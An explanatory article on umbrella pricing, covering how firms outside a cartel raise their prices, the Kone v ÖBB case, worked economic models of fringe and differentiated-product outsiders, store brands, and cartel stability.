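# Umbrella pricing: how firms outside a cartel profit from its high prices

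## What umbrella pricing is

ÖBB-Infrastruktur, a subsidiary of the Austrian Federal Railways, bought some of its lifts and escalators from manufacturers outside the cartel then operating in the Austrian lift market. It said it had still overpaid for them, and it claimed EUR 1,839,239.74 from the cartel's members. The dispute led to the European Court of Justice's ruling in *Kone AG and Others v ÖBB-Infrastruktur AG* (2014), which opened the way to such claims in the European Union.

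Umbrella pricing, the practice ÖBB complained of, occurs when a cartel raises its prices and firms outside it, facing less competition than they normally would, charge more as well. Their customers then pay higher prices because of a cartel that their own supplier did not join.

A cartel is a group of sellers that agree to raise prices or cut output instead of competing. Many cartels leave out some of the sellers in their market, and economists call these partial cartels. The competing sellers left out are called outsiders. When a cartel causes outsiders' prices to rise, the increase is called the umbrella effect, and a customer who bought from an outsider at the higher price is an umbrella purchaser.

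A cartel causes a price rise if the price is higher than it would have been in the same market without the cartel. Economists have to estimate this counterfactual price because nobody can observe it. The overcharge is the price a buyer paid minus the counterfactual price.

In a hypothetical tender for an escalator, the winning bid would have been 100 without a cartel. The cartel arranges for its chosen member to bid 120 and for the other members to bid higher. An outsider who expects bids in that region offers 112 and wins. The buyer pays 8 less than the cartel's price but still pays an overcharge of 12, so it is an umbrella purchaser even though it accepted the lowest bid. Some of ÖBB's purchases fit this pattern. Stanley, a barrister, notes in *The umbrella effect*, a commentary on the case, that an "innocent third party" had sometimes underbid the cartel.

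In the same example, an analyst who mistook the outsider's price of 112 for the competitive price would put the cartel's overcharge at 8 instead of 20. Inderst, Maier-Rigaud and Schwalbe warn in *Umbrella Effects*, an economic analysis from the time of the Austrian case, that using outsiders' prices as the benchmark also understates the harm to the cartel's direct customers.

### From the cartel's price to the outsider's price

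Demand links the two prices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good sells for 10 and that buyers want 100 units at that price. The firms that will later form the cartel make 60 of them, which leaves 40 for everyone else. Those 40 units are the outsiders' residual demand, the demand left for one group of sellers after the others have sold what they choose to sell. The outsiders in this market are too small to influence the price, so each produces until its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, reaches 10. Economists call such a group a competitive fringe.

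Now the larger firms form a cartel and cut their output from 60 to 45. At a price of 10, buyers still want 100 units, so the outsiders' residual demand rises from 40 to 55. The outsiders will not meet it at that price, because every unit beyond the fortieth costs them more than 10 to make. Buyers who would otherwise get nothing offer more. As the price rises, some buyers drop out and the outsiders can profitably make more. If the market settles at 12, where buyers want 92 units, the cartel supplies 45 and the outsiders 47. The outsiders' customers now pay 2 more per unit than they would have without the cartel, even though the outsiders are not party to any agreement.

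The outsiders' rising cost matters because, if they could make any number of units at a cost of 10 each, they would make the missing 15 and the price would stay where it was. Inderst and colleagues point out that a partial cartel has no effect on the market when the outsiders are price-takers with constant costs and spare capacity. There is then no umbrella effect, because the cartel has failed to raise the price.

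Many outsiders are large enough to choose their own price. *Umbrella effects in cartel damages litigation* (Ghobadian, Lorenzo and Sarmento, 2025), an article for the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon, describes three manufacturers, each of which sets its most profitable price given what the other two charge. Firms 1 and 2 collude and raise their prices, and some of their customers consider switching to Firm 3. Before the cartel, Firm 3 would have lost too many customers to its rivals if it had charged more. Now that the rivals are more expensive, fewer customers would leave, so Firm 3's most profitable price is higher.

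Economists call prices that move together in this way strategic complements, meaning that when one firm raises its price, its rival's best response is to raise its own. The idea is familiar in competition policy. Inderst and colleagues quote the European Commission's review of the merger between the mobile operators Hutchison 3G Austria and Orange Austria, in which the Commission expected competitors to respond to a price rise by raising their own prices. This response does not depend on the first price rise being illegal.

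Firm 3 could also keep its price low and take customers from the cartel. In practice, outsiders rarely do only one or the other. Bovin and Bos (2023) summarise the standard theoretical result as outsiders raising both their price and their output, and so gaining market share while the cartel lasts.

Higher prices outside the cartel also help its members, because fewer of their customers switch to outsiders and they lose less business by keeping their own prices up. *Cartel Members Likely to Face Rainy Days in Europe Under Umbrella Liability*, a commentary by the law firm Constantine Cannon, reports that Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court of Justice in the ÖBB case, argued that cartel members implicitly seek umbrella effects because a general rise in prices makes matters easier for them.

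A firm outside the cartel can profit even if none of the cartel's customers switch to it. Suppose one bakery chain buys flour from a regional cartel and a competing chain buys from a distant mill that could never serve the first. The first chain passes part of its higher costs on to its customers, and some of them go to the competitor. The competitor then needs more flour, so the distant mill raises its price. Inderst and colleagues include this route in their analysis, but point out that the competing chain may not be worse off overall, because the customers it gains may make up for the higher price of flour. They also note that a large enough cartel mark-up can push buyers towards products that would not count as substitutes at competitive prices, so an outsider that benefits may appear to be in a different market.

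Any of these links can fail. Ghobadian and colleagues mention supply contracts that fix an outsider's price and buyers strong enough to refuse an increase. Inderst and colleagues expect that outsiders will typically raise their prices, at least where the cartel lasts long enough and raises its own price substantially.

### Reacting alone and colluding

The outsider doesn't need to know that a cartel exists. It sees more orders coming in, or sees its rivals' price lists, and adjusts. Kokott's definition of umbrella pricing covers firms that raise their prices "knowingly or unknowingly", as quoted in Sanchez-Graells's *A first reaction to AG Kokott's KONE Opinion (C-557/12)*, which goes on to criticise her support for umbrella claims. The European Court of Justice similarly reasoned that market price is one of the main things a seller considers, so an outsider can decide entirely on its own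 and still base its decision on a price that the cartel has distorted. ÖBB argued that the cartel had merely helped some outsiders to survive, because their costs were too high for them to have stayed in the market under normal competition.

The outsider also does not break the law by reacting. EU competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, and a firm that sets its own price in response to demand has not entered into either. Economists often say that outsiders free-ride on a cartel, meaning that they gain from its restraint without sharing in it. The term can mislead because, as Inderst and colleagues insist, the reaction is the economically optimal response to a change in demand, not a wilful act of exploitation. Where umbrella purchasers can sue, they therefore sue the cartel members and not the firms that sold the goods, as *Assessing umbrella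 pricing incentives* (2020), an article by the economic consultancy Charles River Associates, explains.

Tacit collusion also involves high prices without an agreement, but it differs from umbrella pricing. Firms collude tacitly when each passes up a price cut that would be profitable now because it expects the others to retaliate later. An outsider under a cartel's umbrella charges the price that earns it the most now, and it would charge the same price if no rival could retaliate.

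A model by Napel and Welter (2023), in *Umbrella Pricing and Cartel Size*, makes the difference exact, though for an open cartel agreement rather than a tacit one. All firms sell the same good at a unit cost of *c*, and none can make more than *k* units per period. The cartel's members charge a price *p*. Outsiders charge a shade less and sell everything they can make. A member could do the same and earn (*p* − *c*)*k* once, after which the cartel would collapse and prices would fall back to cost. If it stays loyal it earns less per period, (*p* − *c*)*D*, but earns it again and again. Here *D* is the member's share of the cartel's sales, less an allowance for expected fines and damages. With δ as the weight the firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's, loyalty pays if

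(*p* − *c*)*D* / (1 − δ) ≥ (*p* − *c*)*k*, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − *D*/*k*.

If *D* is half of *k*, the member stays loyal only if δ is at least 0.5. For outsiders, undercutting is the best choice whatever the value of δ. The members threaten only one another with a return to competition, since their strategies in the model ignore what outsiders have done.

Parallel price rises look much the same whichever mechanism produced them, so the two are harder to tell apart from the outside than in a model. Grinberg, Marshall and colleagues (2026) note in *Dominant-Firm Conduct by Cartels* that American courts have generally held that parallel conduct alone does not permit an inference of conspiracy. The courts ask plaintiffs for further facts, known as "plus factors", and meetings are the obvious kind of evidence. The economist Harrington studied European Commission decisions on cartels and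 found that members of hard-core cartels meet frequently and regularly despite the risk of discovery, presumably because they profit more by meeting than they would from tacit collusion.

A firm outside a cartel can also start coordinating with it. According to historical work cited by Grinberg and colleagues, the International Nitrogen Cartel collected payments from its members to compensate Belgian producers for restricting their output. A producer that is paid to restrict its output is no longer acting independently, even if it isn't listed as a member. Firms also dispute whether they were members, as when one truck manufacturer denied having belonged to the European truck cartel. Bovin and Bos tested the denial against market shares, reasoning that a true outsider should gain share during the cartel and lose it afterwards. Their result supports the Commission's finding that the firm was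 a member.

### How many cartels leave sellers out

Umbrella pricing matters because most cartels do not cover their whole industry. Napel and Welter report that about 60% of the roughly 500 cartels whose market share is given in the economist John Connor's 2020 data set were partial. Average coverage was 87% of the market, and the median was 92%. These figures appear to include the cartels that covered everything. If so, and if the other 40% had full coverage, the partial cartels left an average of about 22% of their markets to outsiders. The data include only cartels that came to light.

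A second, less precise count also suggests that most cartels are partial. Grinberg and colleagues read 47 European Commission decisions on industrial cartels from 2000 to 2010 and found only four that indicated coverage of about 100%, among them the amino acids cartel and the Spanish bitumen cartel. That would make more than nine in ten partial, but the decisions do not report market shares consistently, and some of the other 43 cartels may have covered nearly the whole market, so Connor's 60% is the safer figure. The decisions show fairly clearly that firms with large market shares typically join and that any outsiders tend to be small. In specialty graphite, the two largest producers, which together held about two-thirds of the world market, founded the cartel.

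The share of a market that a cartel covers varies from case to case. Members of the European truck cartel made nine out of every ten trucks, so buyers had few alternatives. The Austrian lift cartel was looser. According to the Court's summary, its members tried to coordinate on well over half the commercial volume of new lifts and escalators. They allocated more than half of those projects among themselves, which put at least a third of the whole market under some form of agreement. About two-thirds of the allocated projects went as planned. The rest went to outsiders or to a member that ignored the allocation and offered a lower price. Even so, market prices and the members' market shares hardly changed.

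How much firms outside a cartel raise their prices depends on how steeply their costs rise as they produce more and how readily buyers switch, and economists have worked out the answer for several kinds of market. The increase on a particular purchase is harder to prove, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the cartel. The nearest substitute is the outsiders' own prices, and the cartel distorts those too. Courts also have to decide who should pay, when the outsider kept the extra money but did nothing unlawful, and the cartel members broke the law but, as Kone and Otis objected in the ÖBB case, earned nothing from those sales. A firm that stays out can get much of the benefit of the higher price without risking a fine, so it is puzzling that some firms join when they could stay out. Others try to undercut the cartel instead.

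## How much outsiders raise their prices in economic models

In some economic models, outsiders raise their prices by exactly as much as the cartel does. In others they raise them by about a quarter as much, and in some the cartel cannot raise the price at all. The models differ mainly in whether an outsider must accept the market price or can set its own, and in how much it costs the outsider to produce more when buyers turn to it.

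### Outsiders too small to influence the price

In *Umbrella Pricing and Antitrust Standing*, Blair and Maurer (1982) argued on economic grounds that outsiders' customers should be allowed to sue. They also analysed a cartel that faces a competitive fringe, and Inderst and colleagues reproduce their diagram. All the firms sell the same good, and each firm's marginal cost rises with its output. The cartel knows how much the fringe will sell at each price, and it chooses its own output to maximise its profit from the remaining demand.

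Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers want 120 − *p* units at a price of *p*. If they competed, the future cartel members would together supply *p* units, and so would the fringe, so the fortieth unit costs either group 40 to make. Without a cartel, supply equals demand when 2*p* = 120 − *p*, which gives a price of 40, and each group sells 40 units.

Once the cartel forms, the fringe still offers *p* units at a price of *p*, so the cartel's residual demand is 120 − 2*p*. To sell *q* units, the cartel must charge 60 − *q*/2, so its revenue is 60*q* − *q*²/2. One more unit adds 60 − *q* to its revenue and *q* to its costs. The cartel gains from each extra unit until these are equal, at *q* = 30. The price is then 45, and the fringe sells 45 units.

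Every buyer now pays 5 too much. The cartel's customers overpay 150 on their 30 units, and the umbrella purchasers overpay 225 on their 45. The cartel controlled half of the market's supply, yet 60% of the overpayment goes to firms outside it. Neither sum includes the harm to buyers who would have bought the other 5 units at 40 but did not buy them at 45.

Inderst and colleagues remark that a higher fringe price may simply reflect the higher marginal cost of making more. That is true of the last unit, but higher costs account for little of the 225. The fringe's first 40 units cost the same to make as before, and only the 5 extra units cost more than 40 each, by 12.5 in total. The fringe keeps the remaining 212.5 as additional profit.

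The cartel's power to raise the price depends on how the fringe's costs rise with its output. If the fringe could make any number of units at 40 each, it would replace every unit the cartel withheld, and the price would stay at 40.

A less extreme fringe might still sell 40 units at a price of 40, but offer 4 more units for each price increase of 1, while the original fringe offered only 1 more. The cartel's best price then falls from 45 to 41.14. If the fringe is already at full capacity, the cartel's best price is 53.33, and umbrella purchasers overpay 533 for the same 40 units as before.

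The overcharge also depends on how hard the cartel's members competed before they colluded. The example assumes that they competed until the price equalled marginal cost. If the cartel instead had two members of equal size, each of which had chosen its output knowing that selling more would lower the price, the price without a cartel would have been 42.86. The cartel would still charge 45, but umbrella purchasers would overpay only 2.14 per unit, or 96 in total. A claimant who took marginal cost as the counterfactual price would claim more than twice the true overpayment.

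### Outsiders that set their own prices

Firms whose products differ from their rivals' do not have to accept a market price. If they charge a little more, they lose some customers and keep the rest. Take three firms whose similar products cost nothing to make. Each firm sells

10 − 2 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (the sum of its rivals' prices).

A firm that raises its price by 1 loses 2 units, of which 0.5 go to each rival. Its profit, which is its price times its sales, is highest when it charges 2.5 + 0.125 × (the sum of its rivals' prices). Economists call this rule the firm's best reply. When all three firms follow it, each charges 3.33 and sells 6.67 units.

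Now Firms 1 and 2 collude and charge the same price, *m*, while Firm 3 charges *o*. Each member sells 10 − 1.5*m* + 0.5*o*. A member that raised its price by 1 alone would lose 2 units of sales, but half a unit would go to the other member. Their joint profit is highest when *m* = (10 + 0.5*o*)/3. Firm 3 follows the same rule as before, so *o* = 2.5 + 0.25*m*. Solving the two equations gives a cartel price of 3.91 and an outsider's price of 3.48.

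The cartel's members raise their price by 0.58 and the outsider raises its own by 0.14, a quarter as much. This ratio is the slope of the outsider's best reply, the 0.25 in front of *m*. Because demand is linear and costs are constant, the slope is the same however far the cartel raises its price.

The outsider also sells more than before, 6.96 units, so it gains from both the higher price and the extra sales. Its customers overpay about 1.0 in total, and the cartel's customers overpay 6.8. Umbrella purchasers bear about 13% of the overpayment, compared with 60% in the fringe example.

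When products differ, the overcharges suffered by customers of firms pricing under the umbrella can be much smaller than those suffered by the cartel's own customers. Blair and Durrance (2018), in *Umbrella Damages*, write that the first group suffers overcharges "just like" the second. But according to Napel and Welter, who quote them, they consider the economic case for letting umbrella customers sue most compelling when the product is homogeneous.

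This kind of model also limits how closely outsiders can follow a cartel's price rise. If the products were closer substitutes, so that each rival gained 0.8 of a unit instead of 0.5, the outsider would match 40% of the rise. The figure could approach 50% but never reach it, because at 50% a firm would lose no customers if all three raised their prices together, and prices could rise indefinitely. The same limit applies to any number of identical firms with linear demand and constant costs. An expert who reports that outsiders matched 80% of a cartel's increase must be assuming something else about demand or costs.

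Inderst and colleagues point out that outsiders raise their prices more when their marginal costs rise with output or they run short of capacity, because serving the diverted customers then costs them more. The size of the response also depends on the shape of the demand curve. The usual prediction that rivals follow a price rise holds for log-concave demand curves, a broad family that includes most of the standard ones.

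If the products are identical and costs are constant, an outsider with enough capacity can charge slightly less than the cartel and take every customer. A partial cartel therefore cannot keep its price up, and the outsider does not raise its own.

Inderst and colleagues tried to show the size of the effect with ten identical firms and cartels of two to nine members, but their published figures are unreliable. Holler and Schinkel (2017), in *Umbrella Effects: Correction and Extension*, reported that the article's profit functions were misspecified and that the error affected its numerical findings. They proposed the standard model of price competition in differentiated goods as a better basis for umbrella damages cases. The correction invalidates the original percentages but not the prediction that outsiders raise their prices. In the three-firm example, which uses that standard kind of model,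 the outsider still raises its price when the cartel does.

### Outsiders that choose how much to make

In some industries, firms find it hard to change their output quickly, or they build capacity first and then charge whatever price fills it. Economists often model such markets by assuming that each firm chooses a quantity and their combined output determines the price.

Suppose six firms make an identical good at no cost, and the price is 210 minus their total output. Each firm earns the most by subtracting the others' combined output from 210 and producing half of the remainder. When all six do this, each makes 30 units and the price is 30. If five of the firms then form a cartel and act as a single seller, the market effectively has two sellers. The cartel and the outsider each make 70 units, and the price rises to 70.

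The cartel has cut its output from 150 to 70, and the outsider has raised its own from 30 to 70. If the outsider had stayed at 30 while the cartel made 70, the price would have risen by 80, to 110. The outsider's expansion halved that increase to 40. The outsider's customers still pay 40 more than they would have without the cartel, as do the cartel's customers, because both groups buy the same good at the same price.

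Quantities here are strategic substitutes, which means that when one group produces less, the other's best response is to produce more. Inderst and colleagues therefore conclude that, for a given cartel output, prices rise further and total harm is greater if outsiders are slow to learn that the market has changed, since they then fail to expand.

In this example, the price stays above cost even though the outsider has constant costs and no capacity limit. As a single large firm, the outsider stops expanding because it takes into account that each extra unit lowers the price of all the others it sells. A competitive fringe with the same constant costs would ignore that effect and expand until the price fell back to cost.

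The fringe model fits a uniform commodity with many small sellers, and the price-setting model fits branded goods. Contracts awarded by sealed bid need their own analysis. *Bid Rigging and Umbrella Damages* (Asker, Caoui and colleagues, 2023) explains why umbrella damages matter in some auction formats and not in others.

### What makes the effect larger

Ghobadian and colleagues list four conditions that favour umbrella effects: a large price rise by the cartel, similar products, wide market coverage and high costs of expanding production. The list is sound, but some of the conditions affect others. Wider coverage and a shortage of capacity among outsiders both allow the cartel to raise its price further.

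Economists often measure how similar two products are with the diversion ratio, the share of the sales one product loses after a price rise that goes to a particular rival. In the three-firm market, a firm that raises its price by 1 loses 2 units, of which 0.5 go to each rival, so the ratio is 25%. With two cartel members, one outsider and linear demand, the outsider raises its price by exactly this percentage of the members' increase.

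When outsiders' products are closer substitutes for the cartel's, a given cartel price sends more buyers to outsiders and raises their prices further. But the cartel may then lose so many buyers that, as Inderst and colleagues note, a significant price increase is unprofitable. Similar products therefore lead to a large umbrella effect only if something else, such as limited capacity, keeps outsiders from taking over the market.

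In Napel and Welter's main model, the price a cartel charges depends heavily on how much each firm can produce. Five firms make an identical good at no cost, buyers want 10 − *p* units at price *p*, and no firm can make more than 3. If two firms collude, the three outsiders sell 9 units just below the cartel's price, and the cartel's best price is 0.50. If each firm could make at most 2.6 units, the outsiders could supply 7.8 and the cartel's best price would be 1.10. In both cases the outsiders' customers pay almost the full overcharge.

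In the same model, the cartel's price rises quickly as more firms join, because each new member leaves outsiders with less capacity to undercut it. When each firm has a capacity of 3, a cartel of three firms charges 2.00, four firms charge 3.50 and all five charge 5.00, provided that the members care enough about future profits to keep to the agreement.

The total paid by umbrella purchasers behaves differently, because a larger cartel leaves fewer outsiders. In the fringe market, where demand is 120 − *p* and the price without a cartel is 40, the total changes as follows when the cartel controls more of the supply.

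| Cartel's share of supply before it forms | Price | Overcharge per unit | Total overpaid to outsiders | Total overpaid to the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41.14 | 1.14 | 71 | 20 |
| 50% | 45.00 | 5.00 | 225 | 150 |
| 75% | 53.33 | 13.33 | 356 | 533 |
| 100% | 72.00 | 32.00 | 0 | 1,536 |

The overcharge per unit always grows with the cartel's share of supply. The total overpaid to outsiders peaks when that share is between three-quarters and four-fifths. The exact position of the peak depends on the invented numbers, but any such total must eventually fall to zero, because once every seller has joined the cartel, there are no outsiders to buy from.

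Coverage has a smaller effect when products differ. Napel and Welter also model seven firms that set their own prices, with linear demand and no capacity limits. They assume a 14% chance in each period that the authorities detect the cartel, in which case its members compensate their own customers. Every firm would charge 18.09 without a cartel. A two-firm cartel charges 18.91 and outsiders charge 18.24. With three members the prices are 20.33 and 18.67, and with four they are 22.25 and 19.41.

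The outsiders' price increase is therefore a little under a fifth of the cartel's when the cartel has two members and nearly a third when it has four. The share grows because each outsider faces more rivals that have raised their prices and fewer that keep theirs low. Even when more than half of the firms collude, the outsiders' customers pay only about 7% above the competitive price.

Some real cartels have covered a share of their market for which these models predict modest effects. Inderst and colleagues cite European Commission decisions that put a cartel in international removals at about 50% of its market and a banana cartel at 40–45% or more. They caution that the Commission names only the firms whose participation it can prove, so the true shares may have been higher.

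The effect also shrinks in the long run if new firms can easily enter the market and add supply. An outsider that expands for long enough might adopt a production method suited to larger volumes. Inderst and colleagues mention that this could even lower its price, but they treat it as a possibility in principle, since the effect is normally a price increase.

### Products outside the cartel's market

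Competition authorities commonly use the hypothetical monopolist test to decide which products belong to the same market. They ask whether a single owner of a group of products could profitably raise their prices by 5–10% for about a year while all other prices stayed the same. If too many buyers would switch away, the authority adds the closest substitute to the group and asks again. An umbrella effect can raise the prices of products left out of the group.

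Suppose Firms 1 and 2 make close substitutes, and Firm 3 makes something more distant. All three have zero costs, and each would sell 10 units if all prices were zero. Each loses 2 units when it raises its price by 1. If Firm 1 or Firm 2 does so, the other gains 1 unit and Firm 3 gains 0.2. If Firm 3 does so, Firms 1 and 2 gain 0.2 each. Without collusion, Firms 1 and 2 charge 3.52 and Firm 3 charges 2.85. A single owner of Firms 1 and 2 would gain by raising both their prices by 10%, so the hypothetical monopolist test places Firm 3 in a different market.

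If Firms 1 and 2 form a cartel, they raise their price to 5.30, and Firm 3 raises its own to 3.03. Firm 3's increase is only a tenth of the cartel's, but because the cartel raises its price by about 50%, Firm 3's customers pay 6% more for a product in a market that the cartel does not formally cover. Inderst and colleagues point out that, in general, the effect on such distant products depends largely on the size of the cartel's mark-up.

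An authority that ran the same test at the cartel's prices would wrongly conclude that Firm 3 belongs in the market. The cartel has already raised its price to the most profitable level, so a further 10% increase would be unprofitable. Economists call this error the cellophane fallacy. The resulting market would be too wide for judging competition, but buyers do turn to Firm 3 while the cartel lasts. A court that limits umbrella claims to the properly defined market could therefore exclude customers who overpaid.

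Inderst and colleagues also use the test to infer whether outsiders in the cartel's market raised their prices. If an outsider belongs to the same market as the cartel, then by definition the cartel could not profitably raise its price by 5–10% while the outsider held its price constant. So if a cartel charged far more than the competitive price and still profited, outsiders in its market must have raised their prices too. This argument helps a claimant who has records of the cartel's prices but not the outsider's.

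However, the inference holds only if the authority defined the market correctly, prices were competitive before the cartel, and the outsider had enough capacity to take a large share of the cartel's customers. A small outsider running at capacity could have left its price unchanged, perhaps because of a long contract, without making the cartel unprofitable. Inderst and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the increase cannot be worked out from this argument. They add that outsiders might use the cartel's price as a reference point for implicit coordination, which would make their increases larger than the models of independent pricing predict.

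### When buyers from outsiders gain

A buyer's loss equals the overcharge only if the buyer is the final consumer or its own sales do not change. The bakery chain in the earlier example, which bought its flour from a mill outside the cartel, also won customers from its competitor. Suppose it buys 1,000 sacks and the umbrella effect adds 1 to the price of each. The usual calculation gives damages of 1,000. But if the new customers bring in 1,500 of extra profit before the overcharge is subtracted, the chain is 500 better off.

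Inderst and colleagues warn for this reason that multiplying the overcharge by the quantity bought can measure the harm very poorly. A sound estimate has to include the buyer's extra sales and any part of the overcharge it passed on. Shoppers are still worse off, because the bakeries that buy cartel flour raise their prices and the competing chain can raise its own in response.

They also find that strong competition among the buyers limits how much the cartel raises its price. If many bakeries can get flour elsewhere, those that buy from the cartel cannot pass on much of a price increase without losing customers. The cartel then sells less flour for any given increase, so it has less reason to raise the price.

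Supermarkets are a more complicated case because they often sell a cartel's brands alongside their own. Inderst, Kotschedoff and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Cartel Damage Mitigation from Retailers’ Store Brands*, identify two opposing effects on a store brand when a cartel of brand manufacturers raises its wholesale price and the store brand's cost stays the same.

The retailer's best price for the store brand satisfies

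[*q*ₛ + (*p*ₛ − *c*ₛ) × *Δq*ₛ] + (*p*ₙ − *w*) × *Δq*ₙ = 0.

Here *q*ₛ, *p*ₛ and *c*ₛ are the store brand's sales, price and cost, *p*ₙ is the shelf price of the national brand and *w* is its wholesale price. The two *Δ* terms are the changes in sales when the store brand's price goes up by 1, negative for the store brand and positive for the national brand. When the retailer passes on part of a higher *w*, some shoppers switch to the store brand, *q*ₛ rises, and the retailer has a reason to charge more for it. Inderst, Kotschedoff and Kuhlmann call this the demand diversion effect. The retailer also earns less on each unit of the national brand, so it has a reason to lower the store brand's price to attract shoppers to it. They call this the margin effect.

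The two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose a retailer with no competitors sells 10 − 2 × (own price) + (other brand's price) units of each brand. The store brand costs it 2 per unit, and the national brand's wholesale price is 3. The retailer charges 6.00 for the store brand and 6.50 for the national brand, and sells 4.5 and 3 units. If a cartel raises the wholesale price to 4, the retailer raises the national brand's price to 7.00 and keeps the store brand at 6.00. It sells half a unit more of the store brand but earns 0.50 less on each unit of the national brand. These two changes offset each other in the formula for the store brand's price.

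The retailer's profit falls from 28.5 to 26. It would have fallen to 25.5 if the retailer had left both prices alone, so adjusting them recovers part of the loss. Inderst, Kotschedoff and Kuhlmann expect retailers to limit their losses this way whether the store brand's price goes up or down, and they ask how far courts should take this into account.

Competition between retailers makes higher store-brand prices more likely. A retailer that sells only store brands has no margin on national brands to lose, so it responds to its competitors' increases by raising its own prices. In the German coffee market, which Inderst, Kotschedoff and Kuhlmann study, store brands became more expensive too. They note that even if the store brand became cheaper, a shopper who preferred the national brand at its old price, and switched only because the cartel raised that price, could still be worse off.

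An outsider may also change the quality of its product, not just the price. Welter (2022), in *The Ambiguous Effects of Upstream Cartels on Downstream Parties*, studies a cartel of high-quality brands competing with a retailer's own low-quality label. Without the cartel, the retailer earns more on each branded item than on each own-label item, so it keeps its own label's quality low enough that it doesn't draw too many shoppers away from the brands. When the cartel cuts the retailer's margin on the brands, the retailer improves its own label and charges more for it.

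Some shoppers gain because the own label's quality rises along with its price. Welter's equations imply that the cartel raises the own label's quality from 0.19 to 0.26 and its price from 0.114 to 0.164, if the brand has a unit cost of one half and a quality of 1. The price rises by 44% and the quality by 36%, so shoppers who care little about quality are worse off, and almost a fifth of the label's original customers stop buying it. About a third of the original customers, those who care more about quality, come out ahead because they value the improvement at more than the extra 0.05 they pay.

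The result depends on how easily the retailer can improve its product. Welter assumes that cost rises with the square of quality and that shoppers notice improvements at once. These assumptions are more plausible for packaged groceries than for a standard industrial material. If outsiders can change only their price, the shoppers who gain in Welter's model would lose as well. If they can also change quality, comparing prices before and during the cartel would show the same overcharge of 0.05 for every customer who kept buying the own label, including those who preferred the improved product at its higher price.

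## Why a firm stays outside a cartel, joins it or undercuts it

Staying outside a cartel looks more profitable than joining it, but if every firm stayed out, there would be no cartel to raise the price. The economist George Stigler described this problem for mergers in 1950, writing that a merger's promoter can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

Stigler's argument leaves out the effect of a single firm's choice on the price, as d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues point out in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983). When a firm leaves a cartel, the cartel weakens and the price falls, so the firm earns less than outsiders earned before it left. Leaving raises its profit only if the price does not fall too far.

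### When no firm wants to move

A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Write *M*(*k*) for each member's profit when the cartel has *k* members, and *O*(*k*) for each outsider's profit. In the definitions that d'Aspremont and colleagues introduced, a cartel of *k* firms is internally stable if

*M*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1)

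and externally stable if

*O*(*k*) ≥ *M*(*k* + 1).

So a member deciding whether to leave compares its current profit with what it would earn outside a cartel with one firm fewer, not with what outsiders earn now.

Their model has a cartel and a competitive fringe, as in the previous section, but all the firms are identical. Suppose there are ten firms, each of which pays *q*²/2 to make *q* units, and buyers want 120 − 2*p* units at a price of *p*. The *q*th unit costs about *q* to make, so a firm that takes the price as given makes *p* units. Under competition the price is 10, and each firm makes 10 units and earns a profit of 50.

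When *k* firms form a cartel, the other 10 − *k* still make *p* units each, which leaves the cartel a residual demand of 120 − (12 − *k*)*p*. The cartel's most profitable price is 1440/(144 − *k*²). Each member then makes 120/(12 + *k*) units and earns 50/(1 − *k*²/144), while each outsider earns 50/(1 − *k*²/144)².

| Members | Price | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | – | 50.0 |
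| 2 | 10.29 | 51.4 | 52.9 |
| 3 | 10.67 | 53.3 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| 5 | 12.10 | 60.5 | 73.2 |
| 6 | 13.33 | 66.7 | 88.9 |
| 7 | 15.16 | 75.8 | 114.9 |
| 8 | 18.00 | 90.0 | 162.0 |
| 9 | 22.86 | 114.3 | 261.2 |
| 10 | 32.73 | 163.6 | – |

A cartel of three is stable because a member earns 53.3 and would earn 52.9 if it left, while an outsider earns 56.9 and would earn 56.3 as the fourth member. An outsider gains by joining a cartel of two, and a member gains by leaving a cartel of four or more. A member gains most by leaving the cartel of all ten, where each firm earns 163.6 and a single leaver would earn 261.2. The nine remaining members would then each earn 114.3.

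Stigler missed that a firm's departure from a cartel can lower the price enough to make leaving unprofitable. In the three-firm cartel, each member makes 8 units. If one left and the price stayed at 10.67, it would make 10.67 units and its profit would rise by 3.6. But its departure lowers the price to 10.29, which reduces its profit by 4.0, so leaving would lose it about 0.4 overall.

Two patterns in the table hold for any identical firms with rising marginal costs. Outsiders always earn more than members, because both sell at the same price but only outsiders produce the amount that maximizes their profit at that price. Members also always earn more when another firm joins, because the enlarged cartel could keep the old price and total output and still save money by spreading production evenly across its members.

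D'Aspremont and colleagues use the second result to prove that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. Their proof starts with one firm acting as price leader and adds firms for as long as an outsider would gain by joining. Each firm that joins earns more inside, so it has no reason to leave. The process stops when no outsider wants to join or when every firm has joined. If the firms are so small that any one of them can leave without lowering the price, the proof fails and no cartel is stable.

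The stable cartel can be very small. In the ten-firm market, a member stays if

*k*² ≥ 2(*k* − 1)² − (*k* − 1)⁴/144.

With three members, the left side is 9 and the right side is 7.9. With four, the left side is 16 and the right side is 17.4. Adding more firms and more buyers in the same proportion shrinks the last term towards zero and leaves the stable size at three. With 100 firms and ten times the demand, a stable cartel of three would charge 10.006. D'Aspremont and colleagues likewise find, for an example with slightly different demand, that three is the only stable size whenever there are at least four firms. They leave open whether stable cartels shrink to a negligible share of the industry under other demand and cost curves.

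The detected cartels in Connor's data covered 87% of their markets on average, far more than the three firms in ten in this example. So either real firms compare different things when deciding whether to join, or their markets differ from the example in ways that make joining more attractive.

### What a leaver expects the others to do

Payments between members cannot hold a larger cartel together in the ten-firm market. To keep all ten firms in, the cartel would have to give each at least the 261.2 it could earn if it alone left. That comes to 2,612, but the cartel earns only 1,636.

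The leaver's expectations matter more. The stability conditions assume that after one firm leaves, the rest adjust their price and carry on as a cartel. If the leaver instead expected the cartel to collapse, it would stay, because it would earn 163.6 by staying and only 50 after a collapse. The other nine could threaten to end the cartel if a firm left, but the threat is hard to believe because they would earn 114.3 each by carrying on.

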